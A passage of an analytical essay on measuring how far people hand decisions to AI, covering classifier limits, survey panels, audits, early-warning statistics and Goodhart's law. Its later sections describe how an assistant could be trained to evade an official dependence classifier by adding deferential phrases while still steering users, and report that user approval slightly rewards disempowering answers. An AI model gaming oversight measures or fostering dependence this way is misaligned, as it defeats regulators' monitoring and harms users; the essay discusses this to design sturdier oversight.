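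Errors were hard to find even though the groups were independent. The answers depend on how a researcher words the question, and poor wording can put conversations into misleading categories. Anthropic's staff address this by revising their questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't, because every new set of results needed a privacy review, so they practised on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

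Some questions that worked well on WildChat gave misleading categories on Claude's data. WildChat contains more casual and creative use, and a question that sorts story requests well may fail on legal contracts. Edwards and colleagues describe the same difficulty with error rates. This suggests that researchers would need to test a common set of questions on each company's conversations before comparing the results.

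Aggregate summaries can expose some classifier errors. Sharma and colleagues wanted to find users who treated Claude as a superior, but the summaries showed that the classifier had also flagged people who told Claude to call them "Master". These reversed cases were the second most common kind in the category, and anyone who saw only the total would have counted them as submission to AI. The error was visible in the summaries because it was so striking, but if a classifier confused asking for a second opinion with handing over a decision, the summaries would look plausible.

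Researchers who have only aggregates also can't ask new questions about the same cases. Suppose 3 percent of conversations in May involve letting AI make a medical decision. A researcher who later wants to know whether these users had already seen a doctor can't check the conversations and has to ask Anthropic to run another analysis, if the conversations still exist. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run even with three groups.

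A few results were also incomplete because Anthropic altered or removed categories that described how users got around its safeguards. This affected less than 5 percent of the conversations in each study, and Anthropic told the researchers which categories were affected and why. The omission is small and sensible for most purposes, but severe disempowerment potential is found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, so removing even 1 percent of conversations could matter if they included some of these rare cases.

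### A minimum design

The companies would first need to agree on what to count and how to define it. At a minimum, each could report monthly how many people used its assistant, how many had at least one conversation with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and how many had five or more such conversations. They would also have to publish their classifiers' error rates. When a company changed its classifier, it could rate one month's conversations with both versions to show how much of any jump in the counts came from the change.

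These reports would still cover only users, and would count people once for each assistant they use. So for the second part, a statistics office would choose a panel of, say, 3,000 adults at random, whether or not they used AI. Members would agree to share their conversations from every assistant they used, answer surveys and sometimes take a test without AI. If the panel matched Rainie and Anderson's survey, about 1,950 members would use a chatbot in a given week and about 270 would use Claude.

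At 500 conversations each per year, those 1,950 users would produce nearly a million. This is fewer than Sharma and colleagues studied, but each user's conversations would be linked. If all the severe cases fell among 1 percent of users, the panel would contain about 20 such people. The panel could easily distinguish 1 percent from 32 percent and could probably detect a rise from 1 percent to 2, but it would be too small to compare regions or age groups.

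For those comparisons, the office could use the companies' much larger records and correct them with the panel, as Lazer and colleagues used the CDC's figures to correct search data. *From case counts to probability sampling* simulates a similar arrangement in a pandemic, where officials have non-random test results every week and a random sample in some weeks.

Many people would refuse to share their conversations, and those who are ashamed of how much they rely on AI might be the most likely to refuse. The office could partly check for this by comparing panel members who use Claude with similar users in Anthropic's published figures. If the members had half the rate of worrying conversations, the panel would probably have missed people with problems. Members might also behave differently because they know someone could read what they write, so the office could ask their permission to compare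 their conversations from before and after they joined.

The third part is an independent audit. In Anthropic's pilot, Imperial College London audited the privacy of the data, but that doesn't show whether the categories were right. To check accuracy, auditors would need to read real conversations, and the panel would provide some that people had agreed to share. They could read all of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the rest to estimate the classifiers' sensitivity and specificity. They could also have every company's classifier rate the same conversations. If OpenAI's classifier flagged twice as many as Anthropic's, the companies' published rates would not be comparable.

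Auditors could work from the panel's conversations without access to everyone else's. They would still need to inspect how each company chose and counted the conversations in its monthly reports, because even an accurate classifier can't correct the figures if a company leaves out its most heavily used product.

None of this would cover the benefits office's agent unless the survey also asked about decisions made by AI that other people or organizations use. Panel members could report whether an AI had decided a claim, loan or job application of theirs in the past year, and whether they could get a person to reconsider the decision. Many wouldn't know, so the office would have to tell claimants when an agent had decided their claim.

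## Could an alarm sound early enough?

If the statistics office had the panel, the companies' monthly reports and an independent audit, it could publish good figures on how many people let AI make their decisions and how many could still refuse. Someone would still have to decide which figures were bad enough to act on, and decide early enough for action to help.

The more slowly a society responds, the earlier it needs a warning. Take the benefits office that starts with 100 caseworkers able to settle claims without AI, loses four of them a year and needs 30 to get through a failure. If it takes one year to find money for training and three years to train people, the office will lose another 16 of these caseworkers before the first trainees are ready. It therefore has to start looking for money when it still has 46, and an alarm set to go off at 30 would come four years too late. If the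 office relied on a survey that took two years to confirm a decline, the decline would have to show up in the data when 54 were left.

### Building an index

The office might first try to combine its indicators into one number, since a single falling line is easier to explain than thirty charts. The OECD manual divides this work into ten steps, and three matter most for an alarm: scaling the indicators, weighting and combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

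The office can't simply add percentages, hours and dollars, so it has to put them on a common scale. One usual method is min-max scaling:

scaled value = (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose residents' objections changed between 10 and 30 percent of a planning authority's decisions in past years, and 20 percent this year. On a scale from the lowest share on record to the highest, this year scores 0.5. If the share fell to zero next year, zero would become the new lowest value, and this year's score would rise to 0.67 even though nothing about this year had changed. An alarm would work better if the end points were fixed in advance or if it measured the distance from a reference year.

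The OECD manual calls weights "essentially value judgements", and that includes equal weights. If an index contains five economic indicators, two cultural ones and one political one, equal weights give the economy five eighths of the total and the state one eighth, which may not be what anyone intended. Overlapping indicators have a similar effect. An index that included both a delegation rate and the share of conversations in which the AI worked alone would partly count the same behaviour twice.

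The method of combining the scores can matter even more. Suppose the office scores people's remaining influence from 0 to 1 and gets 0.9 for the economy, 0.9 for culture and 0.1 for the state. The ordinary average is 0.63, which looks tolerable even though citizens have almost no say in government. The geometric average, which is the cube root of the product of the three scores, is 0.43. High scores can make up for a low one under either method, but they have to be much higher under the geometric average.

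The geometric average reveals a collapse better than the ordinary average only if low scores are the bad ones. If the office instead scored how much influence people had lost, the scores would be 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9. The ordinary average would be 0.37 and the geometric average 0.21, so the geometric average would hide the collapse more.

To test the index, the office would vary its choices and see whether the alarm still went off. Suppose the alarm goes off when the index is below 0.6. With the ordinary average, the index is 0.74 if the state's weight is 20 percent and 0.50 if it is 50 percent, so the alarm depends on a weight that reasonable people could dispute. With the geometric average, the index is 0.58 or 0.30 at those weights, and the alarm goes off either way.

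Even a well-made index gives a poor early warning, because it combines the earliest indicator with slower ones. Suppose usage records change years before the labour share does. If a score from usage records fell from 0.9 to 0.6 while two slower scores stayed at 0.9, the ordinary average would fall only to 0.8. It seems better to give each indicator its own alarm and keep the index as a summary for the public.

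### Alarm rules for financial crises

Economists have spent decades trying to predict currency crises, in which a currency suddenly loses much of its value or the central bank uses up its reserves defending it. In *Leading indicators of currency crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart proposed the signals approach, in which economists monitor each indicator separately and treat it as a warning of a crisis within 24 months if it crosses a threshold.

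Edison (2000), in *Do Indicators of Financial Crises Work?*, sorts every month in an indicator's history into four groups.

| | Crisis within 24 months | No crisis within 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | A | B |
| No signal | C | D |

The noise-to-signal ratio compares how often the indicator signals in safe months and in dangerous ones:

noise-to-signal ratio = [B / (B + D)] / [A / (A + C)]

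Suppose an indicator has a history of 300 months, 48 of which fell in the two years before a crisis. It signalled in 12 of those 48 months (25 percent) and in 25 of the other 252 (10 percent), so the ratio of the second rate to the first is 0.4. An indicator that signalled at random would have a ratio of about 1.

The threshold is a percentile of each country's own history, so it can differ between countries. In Edison's data, a 25 percent fall in foreign reserves over a year would count as a signal in Korea and Thailand but not in Mexico, where such falls were more common. Bespalova (2015), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises*, points out the drawback that this method gives every country the same number of signals, so a country that had never been near a crisis would get as many warnings as one that had crises regularly.

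Kaminsky and colleagues choose the threshold that gives the lowest ratio, which favours indicators that seldom signal. An indicator that signalled in only one month, correctly, would have a perfect ratio of zero despite missing the other 47 months. Edison found a milder case of this among 21 indicators. The real exchange rate's deviation from its trend had the best ratio but ranked 15th for the share of crises it signalled at least once. It gave many signals before some crises and none before many others.

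The rule also takes little account of timing. Bespalova objects that it counts a signal as good whether the crisis comes one month later or 24. That difference would matter to the benefits office, which needs four years' warning.

Such rules are best tested on data not used to set them. Edison set the thresholds using data up to April 1995, then applied them to the following years, which included the Asian crisis of 1997. In Thailand, six indicators were signalling in May and June 1997, just before the currency collapsed. In Indonesia, which also had a severe crisis, few indicators signalled. Even the highest readings of a combined index implied no more than a 50 percent chance of a crisis.

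Berg and Pattillo (1999), in *Are Currency Crises Predictable?*, tested how well three earlier models would have predicted the Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third was somewhat informative but not reliable. Bespalova cites their figures for the model by Kaminsky and colleagues. When the alarm was set at an estimated crisis probability of 50 percent, the model predicted only 9 percent of crises, with a false alarm rate of 44 percent. Lowering the threshold to 25 percent raised the share of crises predicted to 41 percent and the false alarm rate to 63 percent. Another account of the test reports that the model identified just 4 percent of the months before a crisis at the higher threshold and 25 percent at the lower one.

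The models did somewhat better afterwards. IMF staff began tracking several of them in 1999. *Assessing Early Warning Systems* (Berg, Borensztein and Pattillo, 2005) reports that one model with a long horizon did well compared with guesswork, credit ratings and private analysts' risk scores, while two private-sector models with short horizons generally did poorly. These results were modest and uneven even though economists had plenty of cases to learn from. Edison counted 94 currency crises in 28 countries between 1970 and 1999.

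The list of past crises changed as new data were added. Edison counted a crisis whenever pressure on a currency rose more than 2.5 standard deviations above that country's average. In data up to April 1995, Malaysia had five crises. In data up to 1999, it had only one, the upheaval of 1997, which raised the average and the standard deviation so much that the earlier five no longer counted. A statistics office that defined a loss of influence as an unusually large change would have the same problem, because one enormous change would make all the earlier ones look normal.

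Bank regulators use another warning sign, the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the difference between a country's ratio of private debt to GDP and that ratio's long-term trend. If households and companies owe 160 percent of GDP and the trend is 150 percent, the gap is 10 points. Rapid lending has tended to raise the gap three or four years before a banking crisis, early enough for banks to build up capital.

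In *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, Drehmann (2013) found that the credit-to-GDP gap predicts crises better when it includes credit from all sources, not only banks. An indicator of delegation would probably also improve if it covered every assistant and agent instead of one company's chats.

Economists dispute how far to trust the credit-to-GDP gap. *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers* (Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, 2014) defends it but accepts that many criticisms have merit. Critics doubt, for example, that it gives good warnings in emerging economies. Many of the crises in its record happened together in 2007 and 2008, so they provide fewer independent tests than their number suggests. Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* adds that the statistical filter used to find the trend can create "spurious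 dynamics", and that the proposed fixes have problems too.

Measuring distance from a trend seems particularly unsuitable for detecting a slow loss of influence. If the share of decisions that people handed to AI rose by two percentage points every year, the estimated trend would soon rise at the same rate. After 20 years the share would be 40 points higher, but its distance from the trend would be close to zero.

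### Detecting a small, lasting change

To notice an outbreak before laboratories have confirmed many cases, public health officials use syndromic surveillance, which counts symptoms and behaviour such as emergency visits for fever, sales of cough medicine and absences from school. These counts are available quickly but can rise for reasons other than an outbreak, and Google Flu Trends showed how far such a proxy can drift from actual illness. Officials therefore treat an unusual rise as a reason to investigate, for example by testing patients. Similarly, the statistics office could respond to a rise in delegation to AI by testing whether people in its panel could still refuse an AI's choices or do without them.

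A common way to decide whether a rise is unusual is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

S = max(0, previous S + z − k)

Here z is how many standard deviations the latest figure is above normal, and k is a fixed allowance for chance. The alarm goes off when S passes a threshold. Subtracting k pulls S back towards zero while nothing has changed. S never goes below zero, so a long quiet period can't offset new evidence of a change. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the size of the change one wants to detect.

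Suppose 5 percent of adults can neither refuse an AI's financial choices nor manage without them, and the quarterly figure normally varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. The true share then rises to about 5.5 percent and stays there. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, the office might see this:

| Quarter | Share of adults | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 5.3% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
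| 3 | 5.9% | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 5.2% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 5.5% | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 5.4% | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 5.7% | 1.4 | 4.6 |

Each figure is less than two standard deviations above normal, so any one of them could be due to chance, but together they push the sum past 4 in the eighth quarter. The office can also estimate when the change began by finding when the sum was last zero, which here was just before the first quarter.

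Eight quarters is about the average time needed to detect a change of one standard deviation. Tables from SAS, a statistical software company, give 8.38 periods, or slightly over two years with quarterly data. A rule that waited for a single figure three standard deviations from normal would take about 44 periods, or 11 years, to detect the same change, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*. The SAS tables also show what the office would gain and lose by changing the threshold.

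| Size of the change (standard deviations) | Threshold 2 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 1 | 1.1 years | 1.6 years | 2.1 years |
| 2 | 0.5 years | 0.7 years | 0.8 years |
| No change (average time to a false alarm) | 10 years | 29 years | 84 years |

For a risk this serious, one false alarm every ten years might be acceptable if it meant detecting a real change a year sooner. But that rate is for one indicator, and an office that watched ten unrelated indicators, each with a threshold of 2, would get a false alarm about once a year.

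Using monthly instead of quarterly figures would shorten the delay only a little. If most of the variation comes from the size of the survey, a monthly figure based on a third as many respondents would be about 1.7 times as noisy as a quarterly one, so a change of one standard deviation in the quarterly figures would be only 0.58 standard deviations in the monthly ones. At a threshold of 4, the average delay would fall from about 25 months to 21, but false alarms would come every 28 years instead of every 84.

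These tables also assume that deviations from normal are independent from one period to the next. But people who relied on AI more than usual in spring will probably still do so in summer. Bourazas gives the example of a CUSUM designed to produce a false alarm every 200 periods, which produces one every 38 if the correlation between successive figures is 0.5. Analysts can reduce this problem by predicting each figure from earlier ones and applying the rule to the prediction errors.

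Deciding what counts as normal is harder. A factory can measure its machines while they are working properly, but chatbot use is still growing quickly, so a CUSUM on delegation would go off simply because AI was spreading. The CUSUM would work better on figures that shouldn't get worse as people adopt useful tools, such as the share of planted errors that caseworkers catch, or the share of claimants who can get a person to reconsider a decision.

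### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose an alarm goes off in 80 percent of dangerous periods and 10 percent of safe ones, and that 2 percent of all periods are dangerous. Out of 1,000 periods, the alarm goes off in 16 of the 20 dangerous ones and 98 of the 980 safe ones. Only 16 of its 114 alarms, or 14 percent, are correct. Edison likewise attributes the many false alarms about currencies to the fact that most months in the data were not close to a crisis.

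Such an alarm is still informative, because the estimated chance of danger rises from 2 to 14 percent when it sounds and falls to about 0.5 percent when it doesn't. But people who disagree about AI would also disagree about what the alarm meant. Someone who thought that 20 percent of periods were dangerous would expect the same alarm to be right 67 percent of the time.

Waiting for two alarms helps if they make different mistakes. If a second alarm had the same error rates as the first but made its errors independently, both would go off in about 13 of the dangerous periods and 10 of the safe ones. A double alarm would be right 57 percent of the time, but waiting for one would miss 36 percent of dangerous periods, compared with 20 percent for a single alarm. Two alarms based on the same company's chats would tend to fail together, while a skills test and a count of successful appeals against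 the benefits office probably wouldn't.

An alarm's accuracy can also be hard to judge from its record because people respond to its warnings. If a government acts on a warning and prevents the loss, the warning will look false. In currency markets, a believable warning could bring the crisis forward. Berg and Pattillo say it is reasonable to doubt that sharp falls in a currency can be predictable if speculators are forward-looking, since they would presumably sell before the fall.

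### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists have proposed a warning sign, called critical slowing down, that doesn't depend on having seen the same system collapse before. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), Scheffer and colleagues argue that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, beyond which they shift abruptly into another state. A clear lake close to turning murky, for example, might take longer to clear after a storm.

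In the simplest model,

deviation from normal = φ × previous deviation + new disturbance

After three periods, 12.5 percent of a disturbance remains if φ is 0.5, compared with 73 percent if φ is 0.9. The deviations also build up, so their variance is about four times as large at 0.9 as at 0.5. An analyst would therefore look for rising variance and a rising correlation between each period's figure and the one before.

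The benefits office could look for slower recovery after AI outages. If it cleared the backlog in two days last year but took two weeks after a similar outage this year, its staff have probably become less able to work without AI. This would be useful to know whether or not a tipping point was near.

The idea is much weaker as an alarm for a whole society. A large shock can push a system past a tipping point with no slowing beforehand. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010) looked for slowing before the abrupt warmings of the last ice age, found none, and concluded that random fluctuations had probably set them off.

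Apparent successes can mislead too. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that sometimes collapsed purely by chance, then examined only the runs that had collapsed. These runs often showed the warning signs, although nothing had moved the systems closer to a tipping point. Researchers who look for slowing only in the records of famous collapses similarly risk mistaking chance collapses for tipping points.

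The method also needs long records. With ten years of quarterly data, an estimate of φ near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.14, so a rise from 0.5 to 0.7 between one decade and the next could easily be chance. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also proceed steadily, as institutions replace one worker after another. A steady decline needn't involve a tipping point, so it might not show any slowing.

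### Learning without a past case

Currency-crisis models were built using data from dozens of crises, but no society has yet lost its collective influence to AI. In Edison's table, A and C are counts of months before a crisis, and both are zero for societal disempowerment. The share of those months that an indicator flags, A/(A + C), is therefore undefined, however many conversations the companies analyse.

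The statistics office could still measure false alarms. If it assumes that people haven't yet lost their influence, it can count every alarm so far as false and choose thresholds that make such alarms rare. But if that assumption is wrong, those thresholds could hide the loss of influence the office is trying to detect. The office could also add artificial rises in delegation to old data and measure how quickly its rules detect them. This would test whether the rules can detect such a rise, but not whether the rise leads to disempowerment.

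Smaller losses of influence are probably the best substitute for a past case. Suppose researchers followed 200 occupations and recorded how much work and how many decisions went to AI, along with how easily workers could win a pay rise, refuse a change in their hours or get a complaint upheld. The researchers could set warning thresholds using 100 of the occupations and test them on the rest. If delegation usually rose a year or more before the workers' bargaining power fell, that would be evidence that usage records can give early warning.

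Studying public agencies would come closer to testing for societal disempowerment. Among 50 agencies that had given decisions to AI, researchers could check whether the agencies began catching fewer errors, or losing skilled staff, before citizens found it harder to get decisions changed. The sample would need to include agencies that kept control of the AI, because researchers can't measure false alarms by studying only failures.

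Small samples would limit what anyone could learn from this. In Edison's study, a rise in short-term debt relative to reserves preceded 11 of the 12 crises with available data, but that result is consistent with a true success rate as low as 62 percent. Occupations would also not be independent cases, since one new model might affect 50 of them in the same month.

The lessons from occupations might not carry over to societies either. Falling exports signalled before 93 percent of the Latin American crises that Edison studied, but exports were not among the three best indicators in Asia by this measure. Those were all currency crises, and the step from an occupation to a society is much larger than the step from one region to another. Translators who lose their clients can retrain, claim benefits and vote for a party that promises to help them. If everyone is losing influence, the agencies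 and elections that would help the translators may be getting less responsive too. Evidence from occupations could therefore show which signals tend to come first, but probably not how close a society is to a loss it can't reverse.

### Responding before anyone is sure

An alarm that is right 14 percent of the time doesn't justify switching off an agent that pays thousands of claimants on time, but it may justify an audit. Roughly, a response is worth making if

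chance that the alarm is right × harm prevented > cost of responding

At 14 percent, a response is worth its cost only if it could prevent harm of at least about seven times that amount. If $10 million in wrongly refused claims could be prevented, a $1 million audit would be worth it, but switching off the agent at a cost of $50 million would not.

Central Banking's *Bar should be lowered for early warnings on currency crises* reports an IMF economist's argument that warning systems should flag more crises, even if this means more false alarms. The argument is strongest when the first response takes few resources and is easy to reverse.

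Bank regulators already adjust the size of their response to the size of the signal. Under Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital, the guide for how much extra capital banks should hold is zero until the credit gap reaches 2 percentage points. It then rises steadily to 2.5 percent of banks' risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10:

extra capital = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

Under the guide, a gap of 6 points gives a capital requirement of 1.25 percent. Regulators can depart from the guide and can release the capital later, so a mistaken warning reduces banks' profits somewhat but doesn't force them to close.

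The benefits office could do something similar. After one alarm, it would check whether a new product or classifier had changed the data. If a second, independent alarm went off, it would test its caseworkers without AI and plant more errors in their drafts. If those tests went badly, it would stop dismissing skilled staff and let every claimant ask for a person. It should agree on these steps beforehand, because debating them after an alarm could use up much of the time the alarm had gained.

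Some regulators also want banks to hold extra capital even when no indicator looks worrying, because a crisis may come without warning. *From losses to buffer* is about how large this "positive neutral" buffer should be in the euro area. The benefits office could keep a buffer of skills by always employing at least 46 caseworkers who regularly settle some claims by hand, 16 more than it would need in a failure. This would cost money every year. But if the number then began to fall by four a year, the office would have the four years it needs to train replacements, even if every other alarm had failed.

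## Would the indicators survive being used as targets?

If the benefits office had to keep 46 caseworkers who regularly settle claims by hand, a manager short of money could have each of them settle one easy claim a month. The office would still report 46, even if only 20 of them could cope without the AI. The count would stop being a good measure of the office's skill once the manager's budget depended on it.

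This is an example of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart stated in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his warning that a pattern in past data will probably break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Suppose that for many years, prices have risen shortly after bank deposits did. If a central bank limits deposits to hold prices down, people may start lending to each other in ways the bank doesn't count. Prices would then rise while deposits stayed on target.

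Campbell's law, named after the social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will try to distort it, and the more this will damage the work the number was supposed to monitor. For example, if caseworkers pick easy claims to keep up the number they process, claimants with difficult cases will wait longer.

An indicator can fail even if nobody cheats. In what is now called the Lucas critique, the economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that relationships in past data depend on the policies of the time, because people take those policies into account when they make choices. Suppose that people who let AI handle their benefits claims have usually found it hard to get a decision reconsidered. If a new law gave every claimant the right to a human caseworker, more people might sensibly let AI handle their claims, since they could always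 change their minds. Delegation would rise while people gained power, and an alarm based on the old data would be wrong. An auditor could catch a manager who faked the count, but here the statistics office would have to re-estimate how delegation relates to power.

### Four ways for an indicator to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant separate four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

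The regressional kind comes from measurement error. Suppose a ministry tests caseworkers without AI at 200 offices and rewards the offices with the highest scores. Each score is partly skill and partly luck. If both are normally distributed and vary equally, an office that scores 20 points above average will typically be only 10 points above average in skill. Manheim and Garrabrant think no inexact measure can avoid this. But *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, treats it as the easiest kind to handle, since the ministry can estimate how much luck contributes and discount the scores to match.

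Discounting works less well when a few errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest scores can go with worse results when very large errors are common enough compared with very large differences in the thing being measured. For example, if a software fault gave a few offices perfect scores, most of the top-ranked offices would be ones with the fault.

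In extremal Goodhart, a relationship that holds in the usual range fails outside it. People using Claude Code made about 70 percent of the planning decisions. Perhaps those who made 80 percent of them also paid closer attention. If Anthropic pushed the figure to 99 percent by having the agent ask about every detail, many users would probably click "yes" without reading.

The causal kind happens when someone changes the indicator without changing what it used to reflect. Caseworkers who settle many claims by hand may also catch more of the AI's mistakes. But these caseworkers had chosen to work by hand because they were already good at it, so if the office ordered everyone to settle five claims a week by hand, it might catch no more mistakes than before.

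The adversarial kind involves people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant retell a possibly untrue story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect the money. A bonus for every AI error caught could have a similar effect. A caseworker who noticed that the AI always misread one form would earn more by catching the error each time than by reporting the fault.

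### What users approve of

AI companies already train their assistants partly on whether people like the answers. Sharma and colleagues used the rated conversations from their study of trends to test whether this discourages disempowerment. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than conversations overall. This pattern held for all three kinds of potential and was consistent across subjects.

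Ratings were different in some conversations with signs that disempowerment had actually happened. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or made value judgments that weren't their own, and many of these users expressed regret. Approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they still held them. A company can therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find messages that users wish they hadn't sent, but probably not conspiracy theories that users now believe.

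These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated an assistant that challenged them. So Sharma and colleagues also ran an experiment on a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Companies use such scores as rewards in training. The model was about the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and its developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

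The researchers had an AI write 3,600 conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, for instance by asking what to do, and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which ones supported disempowerment. The preference model selected the highest-rated answer from larger and larger sets of these answers. If it penalised disempowerment, the selected answers should have become less disempowering as the sets grew.

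The rate of disempowering answers did not change substantially. Suppose each answer has a 60 percent chance of being disempowering. A model that chose from four answers and avoided disempowering ones whenever it could would pick one only 13 percent of the time, because all four would have to be disempowering. The standard preference model would still pick one about 60 percent of the time.

Raw approval therefore seems to reward disempowerment slightly, while the preference model was close to neutral. The second result is less alarming, but it comes from artificial and deliberately difficult conversations. Even a neutral preference model isn't good enough if a company is relying on training to make disempowering answers rarer.

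Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the approval could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". If so, users are getting what they want, and an assistant that kept handing decisions back would be overriding them. A café owner who is tired of choosing between brands of milk isn't making a mistake by asking AI to choose. The regret in some conversations suggests that this explanation doesn't apply to everyone. Asking users again after a month, once they have seen the results, would help show how many it does apply to. But even lasting approval would only show that people were content with their own choices. A million people could each be happy to let AI decide how they vote, and their government might still become less responsive to them.

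### Who could distort the numbers

Suppose a law fined AI companies whose assistants made too many decisions for users. A company could train its assistant until the official classifier stopped flagging it. This might be easy, because the Opus judge in the preference experiment sometimes labelled identical advice differently just because the assistant had added something like "but you know best". An assistant trained against this judge could learn to end every answer that way, while tenants went on taking whichever flat it picked. Engineers could cause this without intending to deceive anyone, just by training the assistant to get better scores.

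The company could also change the definition of when an AI "decides". If the definition covers only cases where the AI gives a single option, it would exclude an assistant that lists three flats with its favourite at the top.

Employers could meet a target for human approval by adding people who approve decisions without considering them. A caseworker who spent 30 seconds on each claim could approve 960 in an eight-hour day, and the office could truthfully report that a person had approved every claim. Planting mistakes in some claims would show that she wasn't checking them, unless the office told her which days to expect the mistakes.

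Users might hide their dependence too. If an assistant suggested taking a break whenever someone seemed to rely on it too much, some people would learn to say they had already made up their minds. Others might say less about themselves if they thought an insurer or employer could see the ratings. Recorded dependence would fall, although these users would be as dependent as before.

A government could mislead people without falsifying anything, by choosing where a chart starts. The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai, for example, rose between January and August 2025, then fell partway back by November. A minister who wanted to reassure voters could start the chart in August to show only the fall, while one who wanted to regulate AI could start it in January to show an overall rise.

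So far these are guesses about people who have little to gain from changing the numbers. English hospitals and ambulance services are a well-documented example of what people do when they have a lot to gain.

### English hospital targets

In 2001 the British government began publishing yearly star ratings for health service organisations in England. Each rating summarised around 50 kinds of targets, with a few counting most. A bad rating brought public embarrassment, and managers could lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) examined the results up to 2004.

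| Target | Reported improvement | How some organisations gamed it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Kept patients waiting in ambulances outside; cancelled operations while performance was being measured |
| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services went from about 40% to nearly 70% in three years | Changed recorded times to just under eight minutes |
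| Nobody waits more than 12 months for planned hospital admission | Almost nobody in England by March 2003, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland and 16% in Wales | Deliberately misreported waiting lists, at 3 of the 41 organisations that auditors checked |

Some of the gaming did serious harm. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards the target. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

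Other gaming left traces in the data. The number of ambulance calls should fall smoothly as response times get longer. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance services that staff had "corrected" the times, which could produce a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. A statistics office could look for the same pattern in AI indicators. If a rise of five points triggered an alarm and many companies reported 4.9, the office should check their records first.

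Bevan and Hood couldn't say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. According to official figures for 2004–05, 96 percent of emergency patients were within the four-hour limit, but in a survey only 77 percent of patients said they were. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the gap is large.

Later research suggests that much of the improvement was real. *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared England with Scotland, which had a similar health service without the same regime. The regime reduced long waits for planned treatment in both published and unpublished data, though the size of the reduction differed between the two.

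The four-hour target also seems to have saved lives. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023) found that it cut affected patients' time in emergency departments by 21 minutes. Doctors treated these patients more intensively and admitted more of them to hospital. According to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, which used an earlier version of the research, the share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9 to 8.7 percent, or about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

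*Space, place and (waiting) time* is more critical of the targets for planned treatment. It cites research finding that hospitals did little extra work overall and met the targets by treating people who had waited longest ahead of others in more urgent need. This is compatible with shorter waits, but it means some patients were worse off as a result.

Hospital targets were meant to get patients treated faster, so they could do some good even when managers cheated. But an early warning is useful only if it is accurate. Suppose the share of adults who can neither refuse an AI's financial choices nor manage without them rises by six percentage points, and companies hide two of those points by relabelling conversations. The measured rise would be four points, so an alarm set at five would not go off, and the relabelling would not have helped anyone.

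Targets can also make good performers worse. An office with 60 skilled caseworkers and a target of 46 might decide it could lose 14. Bevan and Hood found a related problem in Soviet factories, where planners based each year's target on the previous year's output. A sensible manager would beat the plan by 5 percent but never by 25, because such a large increase would make the next plan much harder. An employer reducing its dependence on AI might stop early for the same reason.

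### Secret and rotating measures

Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Judging by the historical data, a statistical check on deaths among doctors' patients would have identified him in 1988. But Bevan and Hood think that if Shipman had known the threshold, he would probably have kept the number of deaths below it. The check works on the old data because he didn't know anyone would use the data this way.

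AI usage records could have the same weakness. A classifier may reliably detect dependence in conversations from 2025 but miss it once companies face fines based on its results. Good performance on old records is therefore weak evidence that an indicator would keep working once it became a target.

One response is to keep the measure secret. An auditor could check the public classifier against a private one that no company had trained against. If the public rate fell by half while the private rate stayed the same, the company had probably learned to satisfy the public classifier. However, companies could not easily challenge results from a classifier they had never seen. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, also warns that secrets tend to leak as people observe who gets rewarded.

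Secrecy is especially awkward when measuring societal disempowerment, because citizens would have to trust an official figure for how much influence they had lost without knowing how officials had calculated it. A government that wanted to hide a loss could also keep changing the secret measure until it produced the result the government wanted.

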